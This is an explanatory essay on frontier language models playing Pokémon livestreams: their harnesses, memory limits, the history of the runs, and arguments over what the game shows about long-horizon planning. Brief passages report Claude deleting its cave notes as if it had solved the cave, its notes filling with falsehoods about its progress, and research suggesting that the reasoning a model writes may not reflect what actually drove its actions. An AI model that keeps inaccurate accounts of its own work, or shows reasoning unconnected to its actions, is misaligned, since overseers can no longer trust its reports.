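# What Pokémon Playthroughs Reveal About Long-Horizon Planning in Frontier Models

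## The game, the agent loop and the main runs

Since February 2025, developers have run public livestreams in which general-purpose large language models try to play Pokémon videogames from start to finish. David Hershey of Anthropic, which makes Claude, launched Claude Plays Pokémon on Twitch. Two freelance developers then took up the idea. Joel Zhang launched Gemini Plays Pokémon, which uses Google's models, and Jonathan Verron launched GPT Plays Pokémon, which uses OpenAI's. Zhang and Verron started independently, though Mint reported in January 2026 that the labs later gave them some support.

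In a playthrough, a model makes thousands of decisions, sometimes hundreds of thousands, towards one distant goal with little or no human help. Many researchers therefore treat the streamed playthroughs as evidence about long-horizon planning, which means setting sub-goals for a distant goal, keeping to them over many steps, and changing them when they fail. They also use the term agentic capability for the wider skill of carrying out a long task by acting, observing and correcting oneself without human help. Critics reply that the game is easy, that software around the model handles much of the task, and that the models were trained on game guides. Judging these objections takes some knowledge of what the game requires and what the model receives at each moment.

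### What it takes to finish the game

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are versions of the same 1990s Game Boy game that differ mainly in which creatures (Pokémon) the player can catch. The player guides a child through towns, roads and caves, shown from above as a grid of square tiles. The player can carry up to six Pokémon and uses them to fight wild Pokémon and other trainers. Each turn, the player chooses an attack, uses an item or swaps in another Pokémon. Each Pokémon has one or two types, such as water or fire, and water attacks do extra damage to fire types. Winning fights earns experience, which raises a Pokémon's level. If the whole team faints, the player returns to the last healing centre and loses half their money but nothing else.

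The player progresses by beating the leaders of eight gyms, each of whom gives a badge. Badges are convenient milestones for comparing how far two runs have got. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a research testbed based on fan-made Pokémon games, uses ten milestones: getting the first Pokémon, earning each of the eight badges, and beating the Elite Four, the trainers at the end of the game.

The dungeons between the gyms delay the models far more than the fights do. Mt. Moon is a cave with several ladders, most of which lead nowhere useful. The Rocket Hideout has floor tiles that spin the player off in a fixed direction. Silph Co. is an eleven-floor office tower whose locked doors open only with a Card Key, which is on the fifth floor. In the Pokémon Mansion, switches open some barriers and close others. In Victory Road, the last cave, the player must push boulders onto floor switches, a puzzle that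 Google's engineers compare to the warehouse game Sokoban.

Certain moves also work outside fights and open up the map. Cut removes small trees, Surf crosses water and Strength moves boulders. The player has to find the move, teach it to a creature that can learn it, and hold the badge that permits its use. These requirements can form a long chain. Strength, for example, is needed to get through Victory Road. A warden in Fuchsia City gives it to the player in return for his lost Gold Teeth, which are in the Safari Zone, a park that ejects visitors after 500 steps. A player can walk past the teeth many hours before any boulder blocks the way.

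After earning eight badges and crossing Victory Road, players fight the Elite Four one after another and then the Champion, with no healing centre in between. Losing any of these fights sends them back to the first of the four. Beating the Champion puts the team in the Hall of Fame, which is what people mean when they say that a model has finished or beaten the game.

### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and images and returns text. It has no way to press a button, so every stream needs a harness: the software around the model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory and turns its replies into button presses. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy on an ordinary computer. One cycle of observing, reasoning and acting is a step, and it goes like this:

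1. The harness takes a screenshot from the emulator. Many harnesses add game-state data, which are facts such as coordinates, inventory or walkable tiles that come from the emulator's memory and not from the screen.
2. The harness sends this to the model together with the recent history of the run and the model's notes.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a command, for instance to press "up" five times.
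4. The harness passes the presses to the emulator, waits for the screen to settle, and starts again.

The harness also has to keep the history short. On Zhang's stream, the model summarised its messages about every 100 actions and replaced them with the summary, according to his description page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025). Every 1,000 turns the harness compressed the summaries as well, according to Google's technical report, as reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

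The simplest form of the loop is a vision-only run, in which the model gets screenshots and its own notes but no game-state data, maps or navigation tools. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes such a harness, which Hu built in about 800 lines of code and published. Each turn, the model receives one screenshot and its notes, and it can use one tool to press buttons and another to overwrite the notes. After 20 turns the model writes a summary, and the harness deletes the 20 screenshots and everything else in the history. The notes are stored outside the history, so the model still receives them in full on the next turn. Hu started the model with a blank page, and it created its own headings for the team, items, milestones and critical facts.

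### Why a long game tests memory

The harness discards so much because of the context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can take into account at one time. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical turn in Hu's logs added about 1,070 tokens, so 2,000 turns would add more than two million, twice what Gemini 2.5 Pro can hold. Hu's model earned one of the eight badges in 2,000 turns, and Hu estimates that the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns.

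*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model that Zhang used, reports that when the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its long history and made fewer new plans. Google's engineers call the observation anecdotal, and it comes from one harness, but it is a reason to trim the history long before the context window is full.

Unlike a human player, who can remember a locked door from morning to afternoon, the model retains that fact after the next summary only if it wrote it down correctly and did not later delete it. This can work well. Hu's model bumped into a ledge early on, found that ledges can only be crossed downwards, put the rule in its notes, and had no trouble with ledges for the rest of the run. But in an earlier test with the same harness, a much smaller model wrote down that movement failed in every direction, then relied on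 that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu gave up on the run. *GameBoyWorlds* describes a similar case, in which an agent kept trying to choose a first Pokémon when it already had one.

These are failures of memory in the first place, yet from the outside they look like bad planning.

### Choosing, holding and revising

It helps to split long-horizon planning into three parts, since a model can be good at one and poor at another.

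Choosing sub-goals means breaking "become Champion" into steps the player can act on, in the right order. For example, the player must find the Gold Teeth to get Strength. Claude Opus 4.5 got this wrong in early 2026. It took Surf from the Safari Zone but left the Gold Teeth on the ground nearby, although it knew they could be traded for Strength, and had to come back for them much later. Choosing sub-goals is also where a model can draw most on walkthrough knowledge, the facts about maps, items and plot that it learned from text in its training data.

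Holding a sub-goal means still pursuing it after forty fights, a trip to the healing centre and several summaries. The model relies mostly on its notes to do this. When searching eleven floors for the Card Key, it has to keep track of both the goal and the floors it has already searched.

Revising means noticing that a sub-goal, or the method for reaching it, does not work and trying something else. This is in tension with holding. A model that gives up too late spends days walking into the same wall, but giving up too early loses work. In Victory Road, for example, the boulders return to their starting places when the player escapes from the cave. There is no fixed number of attempts after which giving up is right. A person judges by a sense of having been here before, but the model can get that sense only from its notes.

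Google's report on its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, credits it with "remarkable long-term task coherence": the model could change its goals at any time, generally followed them for as long as necessary, and collected the moves that open up the map. This can be read as praise for choosing goals and sticking to them, and the repetition past 100,000 tokens as a weakness in revising plans. Finishing the game doesn't show how good a model is at each of these three skills, because with enough time it may get past an obstacle by persistence or luck. The reasoning and notes shown on the streams therefore matter as much as the badge count.

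### The runs so far

Newer models have since replaced all the models that played in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played first, on Red, and stalled after three badges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to reach the Hall of Fame, on Blue, though Zhang kept altering the harness during the run. It then finished again with a fixed harness in half the time, as *Gemini 2.5* records. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 followed on Red, and TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI* gives their step counts. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 was moving on to Crystal, a sequel with a second region and 16 badges. Zhang raced two Gemini models on Crystal and described the race in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini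 3 Pro won everything there was to win while Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges.

Claude had fewer aids than the Gemini and GPT streams of 2025 provided, and it took longer to finish. Three successive Opus models played Red between late 2025 and May 2026, and the third finished it. Zhang removed aids from Gemini, which still finished Blue. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, from screenshots alone. Hu's attempt to repeat this in July, on a Chinese fan translation, stopped at its planned limit of 2,000 turns. Two more capped runs followed, mainly to test how much the model relies on guides it has read. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* used the later game Sapphire, and *The Brave Wanderer* used a fan-made game.

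The most recent full run used TypeSafe AI's Jev, a decision model rather than a language model, which picks the most likely option from a list and cannot read the screen. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Claude Opus 5 watched the game log and rewrote the options whenever Jev got stuck, and that the list of changes to the harness had 474 entries. Most of the planning must have happened outside Jev.

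| Date | Model | Game | Furthest milestone | Length, as the runner counted it | Kind of harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2025: history* | | | | | |
| From February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Third badge | About 35,000 actions in Anthropic's own test; over 200,000 on the public stream | Game-state data, notes, navigation tool |
| 2 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished | 813 hours, about 106,500 actions | Game-state data, text map, helper models; altered during the run |
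| From 22 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished | 406.5 hours, about 36,800 actions | The same kind, now fixed |
| 2025 | o3 | Red | Finished | 18,184 steps | More aids than Claude's |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | Finished | 6,470 steps | More aids than Claude's |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | 16 badges, Champion and hidden last opponent | No comparable count | Zhang's Gemini harness |
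| *2026* | | | | | |
| Until February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Eight badges, then stuck in Victory Road | About 230,000 steps | Game-state data and notes |
| From February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there | Game-state data and notes |
| About March 2026 | A later Gemini model | Blue | Finished | No comparable count | No map, helper models or tile data; the model could write its own path-finding scripts |
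| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished | No comparable count | As for 4.6, plus a zoom tool, stored screenshots and longer button sequences |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished | None published | Vision-only |
| 13 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Hu's run | FireRed | First badge | 1,785 turns to the badge, 2,000 in all | Vision-only |
| 23 September 2026 | Jev, with Claude Opus 5 adjusting the options | Red | Finished | Under a week | List of options, no screen |
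| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 | Blue | First badge | 160,021, 283,474 and 477,140 game frames | Speedrun benchmark |

The lengths of these runs can't be used to rank the models. One step may contain a single button press or many, and the runners count differently, so GPT-5's 6,470 steps and Gemini's 36,800 actions don't show that GPT-5 plans five or six times better. Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses a turn in Hu's run. Opus 4.7 could queue more presses per step than earlier Claude models, so even two Claude runs on the same stream are not directly comparable. Hours don't work either, since they depend on how fast a model replies. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a 2025 forum post, cautioned that the Gemini and Claude streams ran under different conditions, and Zhang asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark.

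*SpeedrunBench* (2026), the source of the last row, avoids part of the difficulty by counting game frames, which pass at the same rate whatever the model or the software around it. At the Game Boy's rate of about 60 frames a second, Opus 5 needed about 45 minutes of game time to reach the first badge, compared with 11 minutes for the human record. Grok 4.6 needed over two hours. A fourth model, Kimi K3, got no further than the errand at the start of the game.

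## Why researchers and commentators took the streams seriously

People who took the streams seriously made two claims, neither of which relied on step counts. The strong claim is that progress in the game tracks general agentic capability, so a model that gets further in Pokémon will also do better at other long tasks, such as writing software or sorting out a company's accounts. The weak claim is that watching a run shows how models fail at long tasks, whatever the score. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the other, and someone can accept the weak claim while giving little weight to the badge count.

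### How the project began inside Anthropic

Hershey helps Anthropic's customers build agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In June 2024 he wanted to build one himself, and he chose Pokémon because he thought it would be the most fun. A colleague had already connected Claude to the game as a small test. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), Hershey recalls trying several published designs before writing his own, including Voyager, a 2023 Nvidia project in which a language model played Minecraft. Twitch Plays Pokémon, the crowd-played run of 2014, partly inspired the project.

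In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey explains that he did it partly for fun, but also to understand how Claude copes when it has to work "over a very long period of time". Programming a route through the game would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it did well.

For months, only people inside the company saw Claude play. Hershey posted clips to an internal Slack channel, where it was news when Claude left the player's house and found Professor Oak, who hands out the first Pokémon. He considered a public stream in October 2024 but decided against it because Claude would have stopped making progress after about twelve hours. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beating gym leaders, and the public stream began the week the model was released.

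*Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) charts the progress of successive Claude models, plotting the milestones each reached against the number of actions it took. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by Hershey's account, left the house and wandered around. The upgraded version of October 2024 got its first Pokémon and went a little further. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders.

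Hershey was most interested in the change in how the model dealt with its own mistakes. He told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still act on a wrong guess for hours, but that earlier models would have done so forever. In its third public run, the model deliberately let its whole team faint to return to a healing centre outside Mt. Moon, the cave where it had been stuck. It then deleted its notes on the cave, as if it had found the way through.

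While preparing each new model, Hershey also noticed that his instructions to Claude had filled up with warnings against silly mistakes, and that the newer model played better when he deleted them. This is good evidence that the model itself had improved, since it got better results with less help. It also means that the models on Anthropic's chart may not all have played under the same instructions.

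### The complaint about benchmarks

By early 2025, some of the people building the models were dissatisfied with the usual tests. Dianne Na Penn, who led research for Anthropic's product team, told The Information in February 2025 that benchmarks no longer fully measured a model's quality, just as an SAT score doesn't fully measure a person's intelligence. She said multiple-choice questions can't show how well a model pursues a goal.

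Hershey made the same complaint about two standard tests, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has hard science questions. In both, the model answers a prompt and is either right or wrong. He told MLOps Community that very few tests checked whether a model could take in new information, try something else and make progress. He thought this was because ten hours of work is hard to grade. Pokémon is easy to grade, because after ten hours the model has either beaten a gym leader or it hasn't. Anthropic began to use the game internally to measure how long a model stays coherent.

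Graham Neubig, who works on language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point to Mint. Ordinary benchmarks judge a model's answers to individual questions. Pokémon lets observers follow a model's reasoning, decisions and progress towards a goal over a long period, which Neubig thinks is closer to the work people now give to AI.

Long tasks might reveal differences between models that single questions miss. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and every step has to go right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 37% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point. A wrong turn in Pokémon usually delays the player without ending the run, so much of the gap between two models appears as extra playing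 time.

Hershey's experience fits the arithmetic. He said some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark scores looked close to its predecessor's, but on Pokémon the difference was "night and day". He compared it to filling in a spreadsheet, where a model may understand the work perfectly and still be useless until it learns to click on the right cell.

But the spreadsheet example complicates the strong claim. If a small skill such as clicking accurately can hold back a whole task, a big improvement in the game may come from that one skill and not from better planning. Hershey made a similar point to Engadget, saying that Claude might gain a tiny set of skills and beat the game, after which researchers would learn little more from the test.

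Anthropic was less cautious in its announcement. It credited the three badges to "improved agentic capabilities" and predicted "a real-world impact far beyond playing games". It also claimed the project gave a glimpse of systems that improve "not just through training but with generalized reasoning". *AI can’t beat Pokémon*, by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, quotes that line from Ars Technica with some amusement. Anthropic was making the strong claim while launching a product.

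The announcement offered one supporting result from outside the game. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor performed about equally at first, but the newer model pulled ahead as the number of steps increased.

### Other reasons for watching

Joel Zhang says the hard part for the models is sticking to a task over a long time. Hershey's reason was similar, but he wanted to see how far Claude could get with as little preparation and guidance as possible, while Zhang also wanted to know how much help Gemini needed to finish. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the goal of Zhang's first run was to develop, live on stream, a harness that could get through the whole game, and in particular to find out how little of the screen he had to turn into text for the model. This helps explain why he asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark.

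Jonathan Verron, who runs the GPT stream, told Mint that he had tried to think of other games and found none as good. Hershey said in the same article that Pokémon is a good test because it gives the player far more freedom than older test games such as Pong. A player has to decide, for example, whether to train their current team or catch a better one.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, also sees value in games as tests. Discussing the Claude and Gemini streams in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, he said games are interesting tests "because they reflect so much of human thinking". But a language model has to work out what the pixels mean before it can plan. In 2026, after updating an older game-playing benchmark for language models, he said that all of them "fail", according to NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video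 Games?*.

Togelius cares about whether a system's skill carries over to games it has not seen. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* explains why older methods fall short. Systems that learn by trial and error can master one game over millions of attempts and then fail when the colours on the screen change. Systems that search ahead, as chess programs do, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern games can't provide. Language models looked like a way round both problems. If a model finished Pokémon but struggled in an unfamiliar game, that would be hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

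Writers who try to forecast AI took the streams seriously mainly because of what went wrong. In the first weeks of the stream, Julian Bradshaw posted *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He estimated that Claude had taken the equivalent of about 140 working hours to earn three badges, while an average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours. He blamed weak executive function, by which he meant setting goals, ranking them and paying attention to the right things. Anthropic had given Claude a better memory system after the second run. A friend of Bradshaw's who watched the stream closely thought that this improved navigation, and that the better navigation only made the poor planning easier to see. Claude could not balance training its team with moving forward and did only one or the other.

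The stream left Bradshaw feeling that artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual work, could arrive within two years only if some new paradigm came along. He did not think the stream refuted people who expected it that soon. At about the same time, The Information asked whether finishing the game would be a sign that such a system had arrived. Penn laughed and said it would be a lot closer, and Hershey said it would make him question some things.

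Claude finished the game about fifteen months later, and nothing so dramatic followed. *On getting unstuck*, an essay prompted by that run, describes steady improvement in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, with no clear moment of breakthrough, until Claude was barely good enough to get past the last obstacles. The essay gives some of the credit to new tools such as saved screenshots. If the account is right, it supports the strong claim, because several general skills improved together and the milestones followed. It would also make finishing the game a poor warning sign, because the last badge required no new skill.

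Engineers had a more practical interest. Hershey told Mint that he shares with customers what he learned from building Claude's memory system. This use depends only on the weak claim, since a lesson about keeping good notes can be useful even if the badge count measures nothing.

### What the claims rest on

Both claims draw on a handful of features that set the streams apart from ordinary tests, though they don't lean on them equally.

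The first point in Anthropic's case is that Claude was "not trained on Pokemon", as Hershey told MLOps Community in March 2025. It knew some basics from its general training, such as the names and order of the gym leaders, but it had not played the game thousands of times as specialised systems do. The strong claim depends heavily on this, because if a lab had trained its model on Pokémon, the badges would measure that training.

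People outside the labs can't check this, and Hershey's statement covers only the Claude models of the time. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, a post that Bradshaw edited in late 2025, gives an indirect reason to think it also holds for later ones. Anthropic kept its harness sparse even after Google and OpenAI had outperformed it on its own test, which a company set on a high score would be unlikely to do. The weak claim doesn't depend on the denial. Every Claude model on the stream could identify Erika, the fourth gym leader, from its training data, so missing knowledge of the plot can't explain why Opus 4.5 spent about four days circling her gym and walking past the small tree it had to cut down.

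The streams tested thousands of decisions that depended on earlier ones. Claude made 16,884 actions in roughly the first three days, and its options at any point depended on what it had already done and written down. Its second run ended after 35,000 actions because it never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill. A test made of separate questions would have counted that mistake as one wrong answer.

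Milestones give partial credit. Without them, the strong claim would have had no evidence to draw on for most of 2025, because no Claude model finished the game. But milestones are a coarse measure. According to the edited post, four models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no further progress in the story: Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They did reach the same sticking points faster. If the strong claim is right, either none of the four was much better at long tasks, or a model can improve a good deal without earning another badge. The second explanation is more plausible given the faster play. But in that case, a standstill in badges doesn't show a standstill in capability, and a sudden run of new badges may overstate a gain.

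The weak claim relies most on the reasoning that appears on screen next to the game, which lets viewers see the model's mistaken beliefs as well as its wrong moves. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) adds that the game's familiarity helps, because anyone who has played it can follow a technical report that would otherwise be hard to read. It picks out, for instance, the finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on standard vision tests but struggled to read a Game Boy screen.

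The LessWrong moderator who highlighted the Opus 4.5 post for readers gave a fuller version of this argument. A benchmark score means little to people who don't know the tasks. People who do know them have probably also seen how models score, and may be judging the difficulty by those scores. People who played Pokémon on a Game Boy as children have an independent sense of which parts are hard. The moderator granted that a single playthrough lacks the statistical reliability of a benchmark, but still thought it worth having.

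In the post that announced the Pokémon results, Anthropic acknowledged that the visible reasoning a model writes before it acts may not be the real basis for the action. Its research suggested that models "very often" base decisions on factors they don't mention. A viewer who reads that Claude turned left because it remembered a ladder may be reading an explanation that had little to do with the turn.

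The last feature is that Hershey gave each new model the same game. The strong claim depends on this to treat progress on a chart as improvement in the models, but the conditions were only roughly the same. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the stream's harness gained support for the move Surf and lost some tailored prompts. It also began to label the spinning floor tiles in mazes as obstacles, and to wait until the character had stopped spinning before taking a screenshot. The last two changes made the Rocket Hideout, one of the two places that had stopped the earlier models, easier though not trivial. Opus 4.5 got through it. The model was probably better, given how smoothly it handled earlier parts of the game, but the harness had also improved for that part of the game.

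The repetition then ended with Claude Fable 5's vision-only run on FireRed. Hu points out that Anthropic published neither the harness code nor the number of attempts. The result may well be a large advance, but it can't be compared directly with the Red runs.

### What each claim would need

Supporting the strong claim would require several models, from more than one lab, to each play the same game more than once in the same harness. Nobody has published full playthroughs of that kind. A comment under the Opus 4.5 post attributes this to limited time and money, since each of the three main developers gets free use of only one company's models. An anonymous researcher took a first step in 2025 by running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Hershey's basic harness. The resulting post, *Research Notes*, opens by saying that performance depends strongly on the harness, which the writer thought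 they understood until they tried it.

Those runs would then have to rank the models in roughly the same order as other long tasks do, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. One programmer who commented on the Opus 4.5 post found that the model could write a thousand lines of good code in a day with some human review, while on the stream it was mistaking a grey wall for an elevator. The programmer guessed that poor vision explained much of the gap. If so, the game results understated Opus 4.5's planning ability, and a model with better vision would overtake it without planning any better. A defender of the strong claim could fairly answer that vision is part of the capability, since an agent has to see what it is working on. But then Pokémon measures a mixture of skills, and for the claim to hold, that mixture has to resemble the one that other jobs require.

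The weak claim doesn't require the model to finish the game or two streams to be comparable, but it does require viewers to identify the failure correctly, which is harder than it looks. Bradshaw blamed planning, but a commenter on Bradshaw's first post who had watched the same stream proposed separating memory, vision and executive function. The commenter suspected that Claude's executive function might be as good as a person's but looked worse because its memory was very poor, especially for what it had seen.

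Even the facts of an episode can be open to dispute. When Claude's team fainted at Mt. Moon, Engadget presented it as a novel strategy, while Bradshaw, apparently describing the same incident, wrote that Claude had lost a battle. Only Engadget's version is evidence that the model changes its plans when they fail. The run's logs could settle the question if they show whether Claude wrote down the plan beforehand.

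A diagnosis is also more convincing if the same failure appears elsewhere. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* provides an example from old text adventure games, where misread images can't be the cause. As the history grew past 100,000 tokens, models hallucinated picking up items. They also got stuck in loops and, like Gemini on Zhang's stream, tended to repeat earlier actions.

Finally, the failure has to persist in later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 78 hours to leave Mt. Moon on its second run, but Opus 4.5 got through with little difficulty, so what viewers learned from the model's trouble there in early 2025 soon went out of date. Other observations lasted longer. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* still judged Opus 4.5's long-term planning to be poor after the model had won all eight badges.

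## The objection that a children's game asks for little planning

If Opus 4.5 could win eight badges with poor long-term planning, perhaps the game doesn't require much planning. Some critics argue that because children finish the game, a model that finishes slowly has done nothing impressive, and a model that gets stuck has failed a very easy test. Others argue that the game supplies the plan, so even a quick finish would be weak evidence that a model can make one.

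### What children bring to the game

While Claude 3.7 Sonnet was walking in circles around Cerulean City, Landymore wrote in the Futurism article *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* that the model might be stumped by a game "beaten by literal children for generations". Bradshaw went further in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, writing that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would.

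Several readers of Bradshaw's post answered with childhood memories. One could not get out of the first room of Pokémon Red at the age of eight or nine. The player has to stand on the carpet and press down, and many children missed this. The remake FireRed has a rug that sticks out a little to make the exit easier to see. The same reader quoted another player who assumed the game was lost when the whole team fainted at Mt. Moon, and deleted the saved file.

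Bradshaw replied that children get stuck but are much better at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from mistakes. A reader who had played Pokémon games without knowing any English said that a child who loses a fight about five times in much the same way begins to suspect that something is wrong and does something else. Walking and using menus soon become automatic, so the one thing that still fails stands out. The reader who had been trapped in the first room later granted that the claim "worse than a nine-year-old" would have been hard to dispute.

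Children also start with abilities that have little to do with planning. They can recognize a building on the screen, which Hershey said was hard for Claude, and they remember where they have been. They also know what players usually have to do in a game. Adults who have never played a videogame often get stuck in the opening tutorial. Pokémon is easy for children partly because its makers adapted it to them. A reader who had helped to test games pointed out that studios watch where people get stuck and change the game until they don't.

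Claude can also manage parts of the game that are hard for a child. Early on, a character sends the player next door to Professor Oak, who isn't there. Hershey told Ars Technica that this confused him when he was five, but that Claude usually worked out that it had to look elsewhere. A child's experience is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the game will be hard for a model, or why.

People also take many hours to finish the game. *The Environment*, part of the documentation for a program that learned to play Pokémon Red, reports that an average player needs 25 hours on a first attempt. Bradshaw's figure of 26 hours comes from a website where players report their own times, and a reader objected that it covers only keen players who finished and reported their times. Bradshaw answered that Claude is also committed to finishing and knows a great deal about the game. That answers only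 part of the objection, because the average still leaves out people who tried hard and gave up.

Better data exist for the early game. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 playthroughs by skilled players, who needed about 5,400 steps on average to beat the first gym leader. A step in this study is one button press and lasts 24 game frames, so if the researchers counted people's steps in the same way as their program's, the players took roughly 130,000 frames. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to reach the first badge in *SpeedrunBench*. The comparison is rough, because the two studies may have started the clock at different points and frame counts don't show how long a model reasons before each press. Still, it suggests that by late 2026 the best model was playing the opening at something like the pace of a skilled amateur, though the human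 record is much faster.

The complaint that models succeed too slowly is therefore somewhat weaker now, at least for the game's opening, but the complaint that the game supplies the plan doesn't depend on speed.

### Whether the game supplies the plan

A LessWrong commenter made this argument in 2025. A player can't lose a badge or undo a win over a gym leader. Each obstacle is a fairly self-contained fight or maze, and the player can't get far without dealing with it. Anyone with a reasonable chance at each obstacle will therefore "fail upwards" until they finish the game. On this view, Pokémon tests whether a model can solve separate problems, but not whether it can break a distant goal into those problems, because the designers have already done so.

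A simple calculation shows how much the player gains from keeping progress. Suppose there are n = 20 obstacles in a row, and the player passes each one with probability p = 0.5 per attempt. If the player keeps all progress, each obstacle takes 1/p attempts on average, which gives:

Expected attempts = n / p = 20 / 0.5 = 40

Now suppose that any failure sends the player back to the start. Let E(k) be the expected number of attempts needed to pass k obstacles without a miss. The player first needs E(k − 1) attempts to get past k − 1 of them, and then makes one more attempt, which succeeds with probability p. If it fails, everything starts again. So:

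E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / p, with E(0) = 0

For p = 0.5 this gives 2 attempts for one obstacle, 6 for two and 14 for three. The general formula is:

E(n) = (1/pⁿ − 1) / (1 − p) = (2²⁰ − 1) / 0.5 = 2,097,150

The table adds a case in between, where the 20 obstacles form four dungeons of five and a failure sends the player back to the start of the current dungeon. It also adds a better player, who passes each obstacle 90% of the time.

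| What a failure costs | Expected attempts, p = 0.5 | Expected attempts, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attempt | 40 | 22 |
| Progress in the current dungeon | 248 | 28 |
| All progress | 2,097,150 | 72 |

The better player finishes less than twice as fast when failures erase no progress, but about 29,000 times as fast when a failure erases all of it. A game that saves progress therefore hides most of the difference between a good player and a mediocre one, which is the best support for the commenter's argument. This also explains why *SpeedrunBench* measures time. Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both reached the first badge, but Grok 4.6 needed three times as many frames, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

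Pokémon lies between the extremes. Badges are permanent, but leaving a dungeon can reset its puzzles, as in Victory Road. The Elite Four and the Champion are five fights that must be won in a row, so a player with an even chance in each would need 62 fights on average. In practice the odds improve, because the team keeps the experience it earned in lost attempts. Smaller resets are easy to overlook. To finish the quest in Bill's house near Cerulean City, the player has to do three things in order without leaving, and going outside too early cancels the first two.

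How far a failure sets the player back also depends on the player's earlier choices. If the team faints before the player has used any healing centre, the player goes back to their home town. Pleines and colleagues trained some programs without any reward for healing, and these programs almost never visited a centre. Their teams fainted about ten times in a run, and each time the programs had to walk back from the beginning of the game.

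A player can reach a dead end in Red, though dead ends are rare. *The Environment* lists several ways to make the game impossible to finish, such as permanently losing a vital Pokémon or running out of money before the Safari Zone. A reader of Bradshaw's post described another in the fight with Lorelei, the first of the Elite Four. The player's Pokémon can get locked into a move that never runs out while Lorelei's Pokémon keeps healing itself. The reader put the chance of escape at about one in 68 quindecillion, a 50-digit number.

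A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes a reasonable chance of success at every obstacle. If 19 of the 20 obstacles have even odds but the last has a one in 1,000 chance per attempt, the expected number of attempts rises from 40 to 1,038, nearly all of them at that last obstacle. The streams often looked like this, with quick progress followed by days in one place. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, but a model that keeps repeating the same wrong move gets no closer to succeeding.

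The game can't take a badge away, but false notes can undo what the model has learned. According to a reader who followed the early stream, Claude's first public run ended after its notes had filled up with falsehoods about how far it had got and what to do next. Claude had lost no progress in the game, but it was exploring the southern wall of Cerulean City over and over, and the run could not continue.

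### How much of the route the game gives away

The game doesn't supply the whole plan, because the next obstacle shows the player what to do only some of the time. *The Environment* charts what unlocks what. Once the player has the move Cut, four lines of play open at once. The player can fight either of two gym leaders, look for the Rocket Hideout, or buy a drink from a vending machine for the guard who blocks the way into Saffron City. The player has to do all four eventually, so a poor order mostly wastes walking time, which supports the commenter. The game also fixes the order of some long stretches. *Team Rocket*, from the same documentation, notes that the player has to complete the quests against the game's villains in a set sequence.

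But players often can't tell from an obstacle how to get past it. For example, a small tree blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, the player must get the item that teaches Cut from a ship's captain, teach the move to a Pokémon through the menus, and use it while facing the tree. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this. None of the programs that Pleines and colleagues trained got past the tree. The researchers therefore found it noteworthy that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earned the third badge, which also requires solving a puzzle with hidden buttons.

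Claude had an advantage over those programs because it can read. A player who reads the name "Cut" can guess what the move does to a tree. Claude may therefore have relied as much on language as on planning to get past the tree, so its success there is only partial evidence that it can work out a chain of sub-goals.

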